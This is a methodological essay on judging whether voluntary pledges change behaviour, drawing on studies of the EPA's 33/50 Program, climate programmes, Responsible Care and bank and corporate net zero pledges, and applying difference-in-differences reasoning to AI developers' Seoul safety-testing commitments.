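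A general improvement in safety practice would have spread these frameworks out over time. Instead, publication bunched around the deadline and then stopped, which is hard to explain unless the deadline affected when companies published. Some companies might have published a year or two later anyway, so the pledge may have changed the date more than the eventual outcome. This is also evidence of an effect on publication, not necessarily on testing. Amazon and Microsoft were already running their own tests by the end of 2024, according to the scorecard by Wang and colleagues, so their frameworks may mostly describe what they were already doing.

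Any effect on testing itself is harder to estimate, because most developers had too few relevant releases before July 2023 to establish a trend. Developers could fill in part of the record by publishing the dates of the tests they ran in 2022 and 2023. Competitors would learn little from the dates alone, because the tests are old.

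## Comparing signers with non-signers in pollution programmes

Another way to estimate what would have happened without a pledge is to look at companies that didn't sign it, since they face the same recessions and price changes. But companies choose whether to sign, so signers' results might have differed from non-signers' even without the pledge.

The gap that a researcher observes between the two groups therefore has two parts:

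observed gap = pledge effect + gap that would have existed anyway

To write this in symbols, let Y₁ be the amount a company cuts its emissions if it signs and Y₀ the amount it cuts them if it doesn't. S is 1 for signers and 0 for non-signers, and E means the average for the group named after the bar:

E[Y₁ | S=1] − E[Y₀ | S=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | S=1] + (E[Y₀ | S=1] − E[Y₀ | S=0])

Anyone with emissions data can calculate the left side. The right side contains E[Y₀ | S=1], the cut signers would have made without the pledge, which nobody can observe. This term is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out, and the data are consistent with any value of it.

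Here is an example with invented figures. Signers and non-signers each start with average emissions of 100 tonnes. Five years later the signers have cut 50 tonnes and the non-signers 30, so the observed gap is 20 tonnes. The pledge effect could still be almost anything:

| Invented case | Signers' cut without the pledge | Pledge effect | Gap that would have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers were already cleaning up | 50 tonnes | 0 | 20 tonnes |
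| Signers were somewhat ahead | 40 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Signers were behind the others | 20 tonnes | 30 tonnes | −10 tonnes |

### The 33/50 Program

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the 33/50 Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. The agency asked companies to help meet national goals of cutting releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Harrison explains that a company could join just by writing to the EPA and promising some reduction in any of the chemicals. In return, it got a certificate and a mention in an annual report.

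According to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), the EPA first wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 of them (13%) had joined. The signers were mostly large polluters and produced 58.8% of all releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990. US law already required factories to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers had figures for non-signers too.

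By 1995 releases had fallen by 55%, and the EPA counted the programme as a success. Harrison's figures allow a breakdown of that fall:

| Part of the fall | Percentage points of 1988 releases |
|---|---|
| Cuts made before the programme began | 15 |
| Cuts by non-signers after it began | 13 |
| Cuts by signers, up to the non-signers' rate | 18 |
| Cuts by signers beyond the non-signers' rate | 9 |
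| Total | 55 |

More than a quarter of the fall in releases came before the programme existed. *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, put the share at 40%. That share was higher because releases had fallen by only 40% by then. Two fifths of that fall is 16 percentage points, almost the same as the 15 points in the table.

From 1990 to 1995, signers cut their releases by 55% and non-signers by 36%. Signers produced just under three fifths of releases in 1990, so the 19-point gap equals about 11% of that year's total. Harrison concludes that the programme's real effect was probably smaller, because companies already planning deep cuts had a strong incentive to sign up and get credit for them. However, 11% is an upper limit only if signers would have cut their releases by at least as large a percentage as non-signers without the programme, and if the programme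 didn't influence non-signers.

Other rules were also reducing releases. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already forcing companies to stop using them. Those two accounted for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 under the Clean Air Act.

Signing may also have brought a less visible reward, which was lighter scrutiny from regulators. The EPA said it would treat signers and non-signers alike when enforcing the law, but Innes and Sam found that signers later faced fewer inspections. They also found that the prospect of lighter scrutiny encouraged companies to join. This suggests that companies that regulators were watching closely were especially likely to sign, and such companies had reasons to clean up whether or not they signed.

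### Modelling who signs

Many studies of 33/50 handle selection with a two-step model. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, set out the standard version. The first step predicts which companies sign:

S = 1 if δZ + v > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

Z contains things the researcher can see, such as a company's size. The term v stands for things the researcher can't see, such as a manager who cares about pollution. The second step estimates the result:

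Y = β₀ + β₁S + β₂X + αλ + ε

Here β₁ is the pledge effect, X contains other measured influences on emissions, and ε is random variation. The first step produces λ, an estimate of the company's unmeasured inclination to sign, given whether it signed. If that inclination also affects emissions, the αλ term accounts for its effect, which would otherwise distort β₁.

For this to work well, Z needs at least one variable that affects whether a company signs but doesn't affect its emissions in any other way. Several studies of 33/50 used the EPA's first round of invitations as this variable. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) did too, and also controlled for each parent company's 1990 emissions because the first letters went to the biggest polluters.

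Evidence from Ohio casts some doubt on this choice. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its top emitters to join its voluntary Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 joined. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that an invitation led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the facility joined. Perhaps the letter made managers think the state was watching them. If the 33/50 letters worked in the same way, the two-step model attributes some of the letter's effect to signing. The non-signers who received a letter would also be a poor guide to what happens without a programme.

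### Why the verdicts on 33/50 differ

Two economists named Khanna reached opposite conclusions about 33/50. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied chemical companies and found, after correcting for selection, that joining led to a significant fall in toxic releases in 1991–93. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), put the estimated effect at about 28%. Khanna and Damon also found that joining lowered companies' current return on investment, as one would expect if signers spent money on real changes.

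Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, covered 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995. They found no effect and attributed the fall in emissions to an independent trend. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found that results varied by industry. She left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals because companies had to phase them out anyway.

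| | Khanna and Damon | Vidovic and Khanna | Gamper-Rabindran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Chemical companies | Companies in 19 industry groups | Individual plants in several industries |
| Chemicals | All 17 | All 17 | The 15 that don't deplete ozone |
| Correction for selection | Two-step model | Two-step model, also allowing for earlier cuts and for changes common to all companies in a year | Two-step model applied to each plant's change from before the programme to after it |
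| Verdict | Signing reduced releases | No effect | No reduction in most industries |

Part of the disagreement is about how to account for the trend, since releases were falling everywhere. If a model ignores this, its estimate of the programme's effect can include cuts that signers and non-signers were both making. When Vidovic and Khanna accounted for the trend and for cuts that companies had made before 1991, the effect disappeared.

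Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals. This matters most in the chemical industry, where Khanna and Damon had found the programme's benefit. Coglianese and Nash report that the benefit there disappeared without those chemicals, while Morgenstern and colleagues report that it reversed. A treaty seems to have produced much of the apparent benefit of the voluntary programme.

Later studies made similar corrections and still found an effect, so neither correction settles whether signing reduces pollution. Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995, allowed for changes common to all companies, and found that signing reduced pollution. Coglianese and Nash report that most of this reduction came in 1991 and 1992, so a study that averages over the whole programme could easily miss it.

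Another problem is deciding which plants had signed. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, found that the signatory companies in their data owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 had joined. Earlier studies had treated every facility owned by a signatory as a participant. If signing changed behaviour only at the facilities that joined, and all facilities were the same size, averaging over all the signatories' facilities would shrink the estimated effect to less than a fifth of its true size.

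Using records for each facility, Bi and Madhu Khanna found that releases fell at a 35% higher annual rate at participating facilities than at others. The effect extended to the 15 chemicals that the treaty did not cover. Facilities that joined in 1991 made significantly larger cuts than non-participants, but later joiners did no better. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), confirms that the effect looks weaker with company-level data.

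Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also used facility records and again found no effect. They compared facilities that had made their own commitment with sister facilities that hadn't, all within 197 signatory companies. This removes differences between companies that sign and companies that don't. But if a head office signed and then ordered cuts at all its facilities, the sister facilities were following the pledge too, and the comparison would show no effect even if the pledge had a large one. Bi and Khanna, by contrast, included facilities whose owners never signed, so some of the difference they found may come from the owners rather than the pledge.

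33/50 probably had a modest effect, mostly on companies that joined at the start, and caused only a small part of the 55% fall. Evidence on plants' practices also suggests a modest effect. McGuire and colleagues studied which pollution-reduction methods about 12,000 plants adopted, rather than how much the plants released. While the programme ran, plants owned by signers were 9% to 35% more likely than others to adopt a method, depending on the method. After it ended, signers no longer did more than others to prevent waste at the source. They still did more recycling, energy recovery and treatment of waste, but shifted towards treatment, which the EPA preferred least of these methods.

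### Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry

Morgenstern and colleagues studied two American climate programmes from the 1990s. In the EPA's Climate Wise, companies estimated their greenhouse gas emissions, pledged specific actions to reduce them and reported their progress. The Department of Energy's 1605(b) programme, named after a section of a 1992 law, was only a registry where companies could report reductions.

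No public database covered the energy use of plants outside these programmes, so the researchers obtained confidential records from the US Census Bureau. These show what each manufacturing plant shipped and what it spent on fuel and electricity. The researchers used this energy spending as a stand-in for emissions. With the census records, they also avoided relying on companies' own reports to the registry, which later research found to be highly selective.

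The researchers matched names and postcodes to link 377 of 671 Climate Wise participants to the census, which gave them 2,311 plants. For 1605(b), they linked 83 of 383 participants, with 1,791 plants. The Climate Wise plants were much larger than average, so all the other plants in the census database would have been a poor comparison group. But the Climate Wise plants made up only about 1% of the database, which left many others from which to choose a better group.

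The researchers first tried the two-step model. To predict which plants joined, they used a plant's distance from the nearest EPA regional office and local membership of a national environmental organisation. Neither predicted joining well. Without a good predictor, the model estimated that Climate Wise cut electricity spending by 76% or raised it by 82%, depending on the year a plant joined. The researchers distrusted these estimates because a programme that offered advice and public recognition could hardly have had such different effects on plants that joined in different years.

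They put more trust in propensity score matching, which works as follows:

1. Estimate each plant's chance of joining from its size, energy spending, growth, industry and region.
2. Pair each plant that joined with a plant that didn't but had almost the same estimated chance in that year.
3. Compare how energy spending changed in the two plants over the next one, two or three years.

Matching doesn't need a variable that affects only whether a plant joins, but it assumes that the paired plants have no hidden differences that affect energy spending, and nobody can test this fully. If a plant has a manager whose concern for the environment doesn't show up in the data, the programme's estimated effect would include whatever that manager would have done anyway. The two-step model can allow for such a manager, but it is less stable than matching, and its estimates are unreliable without a good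 predictor of joining.

With matching, nearly all the effects came out below 5%, and none exceeded 10%:

| Programme | Fuel spending | Electricity spending | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | No clear effect | Up 3–5% | Gone after two years |
| 1605(b) | No clear effect | Down 4–8% | At least three years |

The rise under Climate Wise is odd for a programme meant to save energy. Plants may have cut their own emissions by switching from fuel to electricity. Fast-growing plants were also more likely to join, and the matching may not have allowed for this fully. Morgenstern and colleagues discount the rise and conclude that Climate Wise had at most a negligible effect on emissions. (Coglianese and Nash, citing a book chapter by the same team, also describe its effect as temporary.)

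The evidence for 1605(b) is stronger, according to a summary of the study *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (2008). But it would be surprising if reporting to a registry saved more electricity than pledging to save it. Most companies that reported also belonged to other voluntary programmes, so the savings attributed to the registry may be due to those programmes.

The small effects also make sense economically. Companies pay for energy, so they already had a reason to save it without a programme. Releasing a toxic by-product costs a company much less unless a regulator or the public objects, so a programme like 33/50 had more room to reduce releases.

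### Responsible Care and certification

US chemical companies wrote their own pledge, Responsible Care, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, when they badly needed to restore public trust. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's 2000 study, which used data for 1991–96, found that members were reducing their toxic releases more slowly than non-members, as Morgenstern and colleagues report. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, they found that membership had no significant effect. The chemical industry as a whole was improving, but no faster than before the programme.

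Under the selection formula, Responsible Care members could have trailed non-members even if the programme did no harm. Companies with the worst reputations have the most to gain from a respectable label, and if they were the ones that joined, the gap that would have existed anyway was negative. King and Lenox's second result, which suggests a pledge effect near zero, is therefore the better guide. A 2015 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which Griffiths and colleagues summarise, likewise found that members improved no more than non-members and may have done worse.

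Responsible Care had no outside auditors until 2002. Research on other schemes suggests that outside certification helps a little. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact, and an independent body can certify that a facility meets it. Coglianese and Nash describe one of the most careful studies of the standard, in which Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities spent about one week less out of compliance with the law than other facilities. Their toxic releases also fell somewhat, though Potoski and Prakash admitted that the improvement was not very large.

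In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, companies hired outside auditors to find violations, fixed them, and received a certificate that protected them from inspection for two years. Afterwards, certified plants were as likely as others to be fined. That may still be an improvement, because the programme had attracted dirtier plants that had been in trouble with regulators. As with Responsible Care, whether the programme worked depends on how the plants would have behaved without it.

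### What the pooled studies found

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of nine studies of programmes such as 33/50, Responsible Care and ISO 14001. The studies were published between 1999 and 2007 and covered more than 30,000 companies. According to *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, the environmental performance of companies that stayed out was 7.7% better than that of companies that took part. Where participants monitored themselves, non-participants did 24% better. Darnall attributes this to some companies joining for the credit and then ignoring the goals when there are no outside checks.

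This is plausible, but the 24% doesn't measure what would happen if a programme hired auditors. A programme that never checks its members probably also attracts companies that don't want to be checked, and those companies might have done worse anyway. However many companies they cover, nine studies can compare only a few programmes, and those programmes differed in much more than their monitoring. Disputes about the individual studies also apply to their average. The 33/50 research shows that dropping two chemicals or changing the comparison group can completely change a study's conclusion.

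Coglianese and Nash reviewed the evidence but did not combine the results into a single estimate. The statistically significant improvements that studies found were usually small, and the programmes that worked best were those in which companies faced community pressure and a threat of regulation. The 33/50 Program involved such a threat, and companies in states with strong environmental groups cut their releases more. Electricity companies in the Climate Challenge faced little threat, and studies found no difference between the emissions cuts of participants and non-participants.

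A threat of regulation also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it usually applies to non-signers as well. If both groups cut emissions to avoid a new law, the gap between them will be small even if the threat led to large cuts. The comparison measures only what signing added to the effect of the threat, so it can't show how much the threat itself reduced emissions.

Coglianese and Nash add that a programme's total effect depends on how many companies join as well as how much each one changes. The two tend to conflict because governments usually set demanding entry conditions for programmes with valuable rewards, so few companies apply. The EPA's Performance Track, which offered lighter regulation to environmental leaders, peaked at about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities.

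### What this predicts about AI pledges

A reasonable starting expectation from the pollution studies is that an AI developer's testing pledge will probably change little if nobody checks it and there is no serious threat of regulation. The studies also give good reason to distrust any claim that a pledge works when the evidence is that its signatories test more than other companies do.

The averages from pollution programmes can't predict how large an effect AI developers' pledges will have. Darnall and Sides's 7.7% is based on changes in things like pollution and recycling, and it can't sensibly be converted into capability tests run or dangers found. It is also an average over thousands of companies, whereas only about 20 have signed the Seoul pledge, and the actions of a handful of them matter most. The average effect could be near zero even if one leading developer changed its practice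 a great deal.

AI pledges also differ from most pollution programmes in the share of companies that signed. The EPA persuaded 13% of the companies it invited to join 33/50, while nearly all the leading American AI developers signed the White House or Seoul pledge. This broad coverage leaves researchers with hardly any non-signers for comparison. There is also no AI equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, with comparable figures on the testing that signers and non-signers do.

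The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index shows how a raw comparison of signers with non-signers could mislead. Seven of its nine companies had signed the Seoul pledge, and their overall scores averaged 1.45 out of 4.3. The two that hadn't, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, averaged 0.67. But the signers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were testing for dangerous capabilities before they signed anything, and the Index gives credit for signing. It is fairer to compare Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek with Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory in the Index. Z.ai scored above DeepSeek but almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, and all three got an F for risk assessment. Most of the apparent advantage of signing disappears when the companies are more alike, although three companies are far too few to estimate an effect.

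A chemical industry pledge from 1999 is a closer precedent for AI developers' pledges than most of the programmes in the averages, because companies promised to test their products. They agreed to supply basic data on the health and environmental effects of widely used chemicals. More than 190 companies made commitments covering over 1,100 chemicals in the first round, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. Those figures count promises, not completed tests. Companies had until 1 December 1999 to sign up, after which the EPA planned to require tests of any chemical that nobody had volunteered to cover. By contrast, the AI developers that signed in 2023 and 2024 faced only a general possibility of regulation, with no date and no stated consequence for staying out.

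## Before-and-after comparisons with a control group

Difference-in-differences deals with part of the selection problem by measuring how much the signatories changed after the pledge and subtracting how much the non-signatories changed over the same period.

Here is an example with invented figures for banks' lending to coal companies, in billions of euros:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
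| Banks that signed | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Banks that didn't | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 |

The signatories cut their lending by €3 billion, but the other banks also cut theirs, by €2 billion. The estimated effect of the pledge is therefore a cut of €1 billion.

This is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. In the example, it means that the signatories' lending would have fallen from 10 to 8. It doesn't matter that they lent more to begin with, because a fixed difference is the same before and after and cancels out. A difference in trend does not cancel out. If the signatories were already leaving coal faster than other banks, the method wrongly attributes the extra speed to the pledge. (In the selection formula for the pollution programmes, where the outcome was already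 a change, the assumption sets the gap that would have existed anyway to zero.)

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the pledge. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but nobody can observe whether the trends would have stayed similar without the pledge.

The trends may also be parallel in percentages but not in euros. Suppose signatories cut their lending from 100 to 80 and non-signatories from 50 to 40. The signatories cut twice as much in euros, but both groups cut by a fifth, so the estimated effect in percentages is zero. Percentages are usually more sensible when signatories are much bigger than non-signatories.

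Companies often sign in different years, and a careless comparison may use early signers as the control group for later ones. Suppose one bank signs in 2021 and another in 2023, and signing makes each bank cut an extra €1 billion every year from then on. Both banks make the extra cut in 2023, so comparing them in that year shows no effect. Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing each signer only with companies that have not yet signed.

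Companies may also start to change before they sign. If a bank cuts its lending early to prepare for the pledge, the comparison misses part of the pledge's effect, as a trend comparison does. But the lending figures would look the same if the bank was cutting its lending for other reasons and signed because it had little left to do to meet the pledge, in which case the pledge caused none of the cut.

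### Which banks promised net zero

The best-known bank climate pledge was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050. A company or portfolio reaches net zero when removals of greenhouse gas from the atmosphere match its remaining emissions. Within 18 months of joining, each bank had to set targets for 2030 or sooner in the sectors it considered most important, such as power generation or oil and gas. A bank that failed to report its progress could lose its membership, but it was unclear whether missing a target carried any penalty.

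In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) tested whether joining changed what European banks did. They followed lending from 2018 to 2023 using AnaCredit, the European Central Bank's loan registry, which covers nearly all lending to companies in the euro area. Banks must report their loans to a firm once they total more than €25,000. The registry records the lender, borrower, amount and interest rate of each loan, so the researchers did not have to rely on what banks chose to publish. They also used supervisory data on worldwide lending, because most of these banks' loans to mining companies go to borrowers outside the euro area.

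Of the 331 banking groups in the registry, 34 had joined the alliance, 27 of them in 2021. Members were much larger on average, with assets of €446 billion in 2018, compared with about €30 billion for the other banks. They also lent proportionally more to polluters. Mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.4% of their worldwide lending, compared with 0.5% for the other banks. The 33/50 Program similarly attracted mostly large polluters.

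Banks may have benefited quickly from joining the alliance. After it began, members' sustainability ratings from MSCI rose by more than half a notch on average (a notch is one step, such as from AA to AAA). This part of the study has no control group, so it doesn't show whether ratings also rose at other banks.

### A fall in lending that the pledge didn't cause

In a January 2024 draft of their paper, Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024) first reported that members' lending to the sectors they had targeted fell by about 20% after they joined. A bank would probably put this figure in its own progress report. Lending to the targeted sectors also fell by 13% relative to members' lending to other sectors. A bank could truthfully publish either figure and say it was keeping its promise.

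But lending depends on borrowers as well as banks. If power companies want fewer loans because of new technology or a change in government policy, lending to them falls at every bank, whether or not it has signed a pledge. Comparing targeted sectors with other sectors at the same bank doesn't solve this, because demand can fall in one sector but not in another.

The researchers therefore added a third comparison, with banks outside the alliance, which makes the method a triple difference. These figures are invented, but the signatories' row is close to the real result:

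| Change in lending | Targeted sectors | Other sectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that signed | −20% | −7% | −13 points |
| Banks that didn't | −18% | −5% | −13 points |
| Triple difference | | | 0 |

If banks that made no pledge also moved away from the targeted sectors, the pledge doesn't explain the move. The strictest version of the test compares banks that lend to the same firm in the same year. When a steelmaker needs less money, all its banks are affected, so any remaining difference between them more likely reflects the banks' own choices. This version excludes firms with only one bank, which shrinks the sample from 10.2 million yearly observations to 2.5 million.

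Once the comparison included other banks, the fall in lending disappeared. In the strictest version, members' lending to targeted sectors was about 1% higher than the comparison predicted, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relative to other banks, members also became three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new firm in those sectors and about one point more likely to stop lending to an existing one. They did not charge targeted firms noticeably higher interest.

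Polluters switching from members to other banks can't explain a result near zero, because that would have increased the other banks' lending and made the gap between the groups look larger than the members' own cut. The result could be near zero if the alliance had persuaded the whole industry to lend less to polluting sectors, since members and non-members would then have cut lending together. However, in the supervisory data, worldwide lending to mining stayed roughly stable in both groups, so there was no general retreat from that sector.

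### When "no effect" is a finding

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the effect was small or that the data were too noisy to reveal it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, helps tell these apart. Intervals of −40% to +40% and −1% to +1% both include zero, so neither result is significant, but only the second shows that the effect was small.

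Sastry and colleagues write that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects". Converting their main results from logarithms into percentages shows where this holds:

| Outcome after a bank joined | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to targeted sectors, same borrower | +1% | −3% to +5% |
| Lending to euro-area mining firms, same borrower | −1% | −13% to +12% |
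| Worldwide lending to mining | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Project finance for renewable power | +9% | −27% to +62% |
| Borrowers' verified emissions | −1% | −7% to +5% |

The claim is well supported for the targeted sectors. The results are consistent with the pledge having cut members' lending to those sectors by 2%, but not by 10%. A pledge meant to transform lending should have had a larger effect, so this is a much stronger result than a failure to find an effect.

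The claim is too strong for renewable power. The researchers identified green projects by searching loan records for words such as "wind" and "solar" in several languages, and found no significant increase in financing for them at member banks. But the interval is so wide that the pledge might have raised this financing by half.

Borrowers' emissions matter most for the climate, because a bank can keep lending to polluters while pressing them to cut their emissions. The researchers used verified emissions figures for 844 firms in the European Union's carbon market, which requires companies to monitor what they emit. They compared firms whose main lender had joined with firms whose main lender had not. A fall in emissions of more than about 7% is unlikely, but the data are consistent with a fall of 5%, which would be well worth having.

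The study also found that firms were no more likely to set their own validated climate targets after their main bank joined. The interval for this result is extremely narrow in percentage points, but fewer than 200 of the more than one million firms in the registry had such targets. In the version that focuses on targeted sectors, the interval extends up to only about 0.02 percentage points. Just 0.01% of all firms had a target in an average year, so even an increase of that size would have more than doubled the rate. An interval rules out an important effect only if it is narrow compared with the starting level.

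A large sample doesn't guarantee precision either. Loans from the same bank largely reflect the decisions of one management, so the number of banks matters more than the number of loans. The researchers allow for this by grouping each bank's observations when they calculate the confidence intervals.

These results don't show that any bank broke its pledge, because most targets were for 2030 and the data end in 2023, about two years after most members joined. The targets were also for the emissions a bank finances, which can fall without any cut in lending if its borrowers emit less. The study estimates that the pledge's effect on lending to targeted sectors was close to zero in those first years.

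Nobody will be able to check the 2030 targets against the alliance's own membership, because the alliance has closed. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported that it shut in October 2025, though its guidance on setting targets stayed public. Goldman Sachs had left in December 2024, and the other big Wall Street banks soon followed. According to Trellis' *A reckoning with reality* (2025), members' combined assets fell from $75.5 trillion in November 2024 to $42.2 trillion the following August. These departures allow a test of whether membership held back lending to polluters. If it did, that lending should have risen at banks that left, relative to banks that stayed until the end. However, the departures followed Donald Trump's election, which also changed the prospects of oil and gas companies and makes any rise harder to attribute to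 leaving the alliance.

### Net zero targets at large companies

A bank's pledge works mostly through its borrowers, while a manufacturer that pledges net zero can cut its own emissions directly. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied net zero pledges at some of the world's largest emitters. Among the 1,972 companies in their sample, the number with a long-term net zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

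The sample comes from the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), an investor-led project that assesses how companies manage climate change. TPI chooses companies by their emissions and market value, mostly in high-emission sectors. Many earlier studies instead used companies that had volunteered to report to a climate platform, which are probably keener on climate action than other firms.

Companies with better climate management were more likely to adopt a target the following year, so a raw comparison would have favoured the adopters. Dietz and Hastreiter therefore used propensity score matching, as Morgenstern and colleagues did for Climate Wise. They estimated each company's chance of adopting a target from its market value, emissions, emissions relative to revenue, management score, region and sector. Before matching, adopters averaged 1.84 for climate management and non-adopters 1.21.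 In the matched sample of 906 companies, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73.

Matching makes the companies similar only on the measures used to match them. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at each adopter with the change over the same period at matched companies that had not adopted yet. This avoids using early adopters as a control group for late ones.

Corporate emissions are hard to measure, so the study used more than one source:

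| Data | Companies | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucost, total emissions | About 1,600 | Emissions from operations, bought energy and suppliers | Estimates emissions for companies that don't report them |
| Trucost, emissions per unit of revenue | About 1,600 | The same emissions divided by sales | Falls when prices rise, even if the factory hasn't changed |
| TPI, emissions per unit of output | About 200 | Emissions per tonne of steel or unit of energy, for example | Too few companies for matching |

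Between 2019 and 2023, the companies' total emissions fell by about 7% on average, while emissions relative to revenue fell by about a quarter. A researcher who used only the revenue measure could mistake growing sales for cleaner production.

On both Trucost measures, adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. Afterwards, the estimated effects were mostly negative, especially for total emissions two to three years later, but every confidence interval included zero, so the data are consistent with either a modest cut or no effect. The estimated fall was larger on the TPI measure, and it was statistically significant for companies that adopted in 2021 and 2022. But that comparison did not use matched companies, so it is more exposed to selection bias.

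### Improvements that began before the promise

Emissions can take years to change after a company makes a decision, so Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at how companies manage climate issues. They used 13 yes-or-no indicators for about 1,400 companies from 2019 to 2023. Some are basic, such as publishing a climate policy or making a board member responsible for it. Others are more demanding, such as planning for different climate scenarios or charging the company's own departments for carbon.

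On a simple count of these practices, adopters did not pull ahead of their matches. On TPI's staircase, where a company must complete each level before reaching the next, they were significantly behind after three years. Adopting a target probably didn't make companies worse at these practices, because most adopters already had the basic ones and the other companies were catching up. A company that already has a climate policy can't adopt one again, so the gap had to narrow once the others wrote theirs.

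On a score that gave more weight to rarer practices, however, adopters improved relative to their matches and kept improving. This improvement had already begun in the year before they announced the target, mostly among companies that announced in 2021. These companies may have been preparing for the announcement, or they may have changed strategy first and announced a target as a result, in which case the target didn't cause the change.

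Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". They see a target as part of a gradual change that a company has often already begun. This sounds more favourable than the conclusion about the banks, in large part because the corporate study couldn't rule out a modest cut in emissions, and its estimates leaned towards one. The bank study could rule out all but a small cut in lending to targeted sectors.

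The two studies also use different standards. A target that makes an existing strategy public isn't symbolic, because the company is changing, but the pledge itself may have almost no effect, because the company would have changed anyway. The management data give fairly good support to the claim that targets are "not purely symbolic", which is a claim about substantive change. They give much weaker support to the idea that announcing a target causes a company to do more, although a public target might make a strategy harder to abandon later.

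### Trying the method on the Seoul pledge

Seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index had signed the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute lists how each one described its testing for biological and chemical risks:

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Described such tests for its flagship model | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
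| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | No details | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

On the Index's scale from 0 to 4.3, the signers' grades average 1.27 and the non-signers' average zero. If the two non-signers had been chosen at random from the nine companies, there would have been a one in six chance of a gap this large. Four companies got an F, so six of the 36 possible pairs have an average of zero. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty before they call a result significant. The overall scores also give a one in six chance, since six of the 36 pairs have an average at least as low as that of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

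With only two non-signers, even the most extreme result would be weak evidence. If Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had been the only companies with an F, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in 36. This calculation also treats the non-signers as randomly chosen, although both are Chinese and work under a different government and in a different market from most of the signers.

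Whether a company had signed wasn't the main difference between high and low scorers in the previous edition either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the other companies, which included three signers (Meta, xAI and Z.ai) and both non-signers.

All of this compares companies only after the pledge. A difference-in-differences estimate also needs figures from before May 2024, and the institute published its first Index after the Seoul summit. The nearest substitute is a count of companies that had published capability tests. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so before Seoul. If none of the other five had, which is an assumption, the four numbers are:

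| Companies publishing capability tests | Before Seoul | By June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven signers | 4 (57%) | 5 (71%) | +14 points |
| Two non-signers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated pledge effect is 14 percentage points, all of it from xAI. One company's decision can't show how the pledge affected the industry, particularly when one of the Index's reviewers found that company's elicitation weak. The four leaders were already publishing tests, so this count would not change even if the pledge made them test more thoroughly. A count of basic practices similarly missed the more demanding improvements at companies with net zero targets.

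Counting model releases instead of companies wouldn't help much, because there would still be only two companies that hadn't signed. OpenAI might release ten models in a year, but those releases share a safety team and management, so they aren't ten independent observations.

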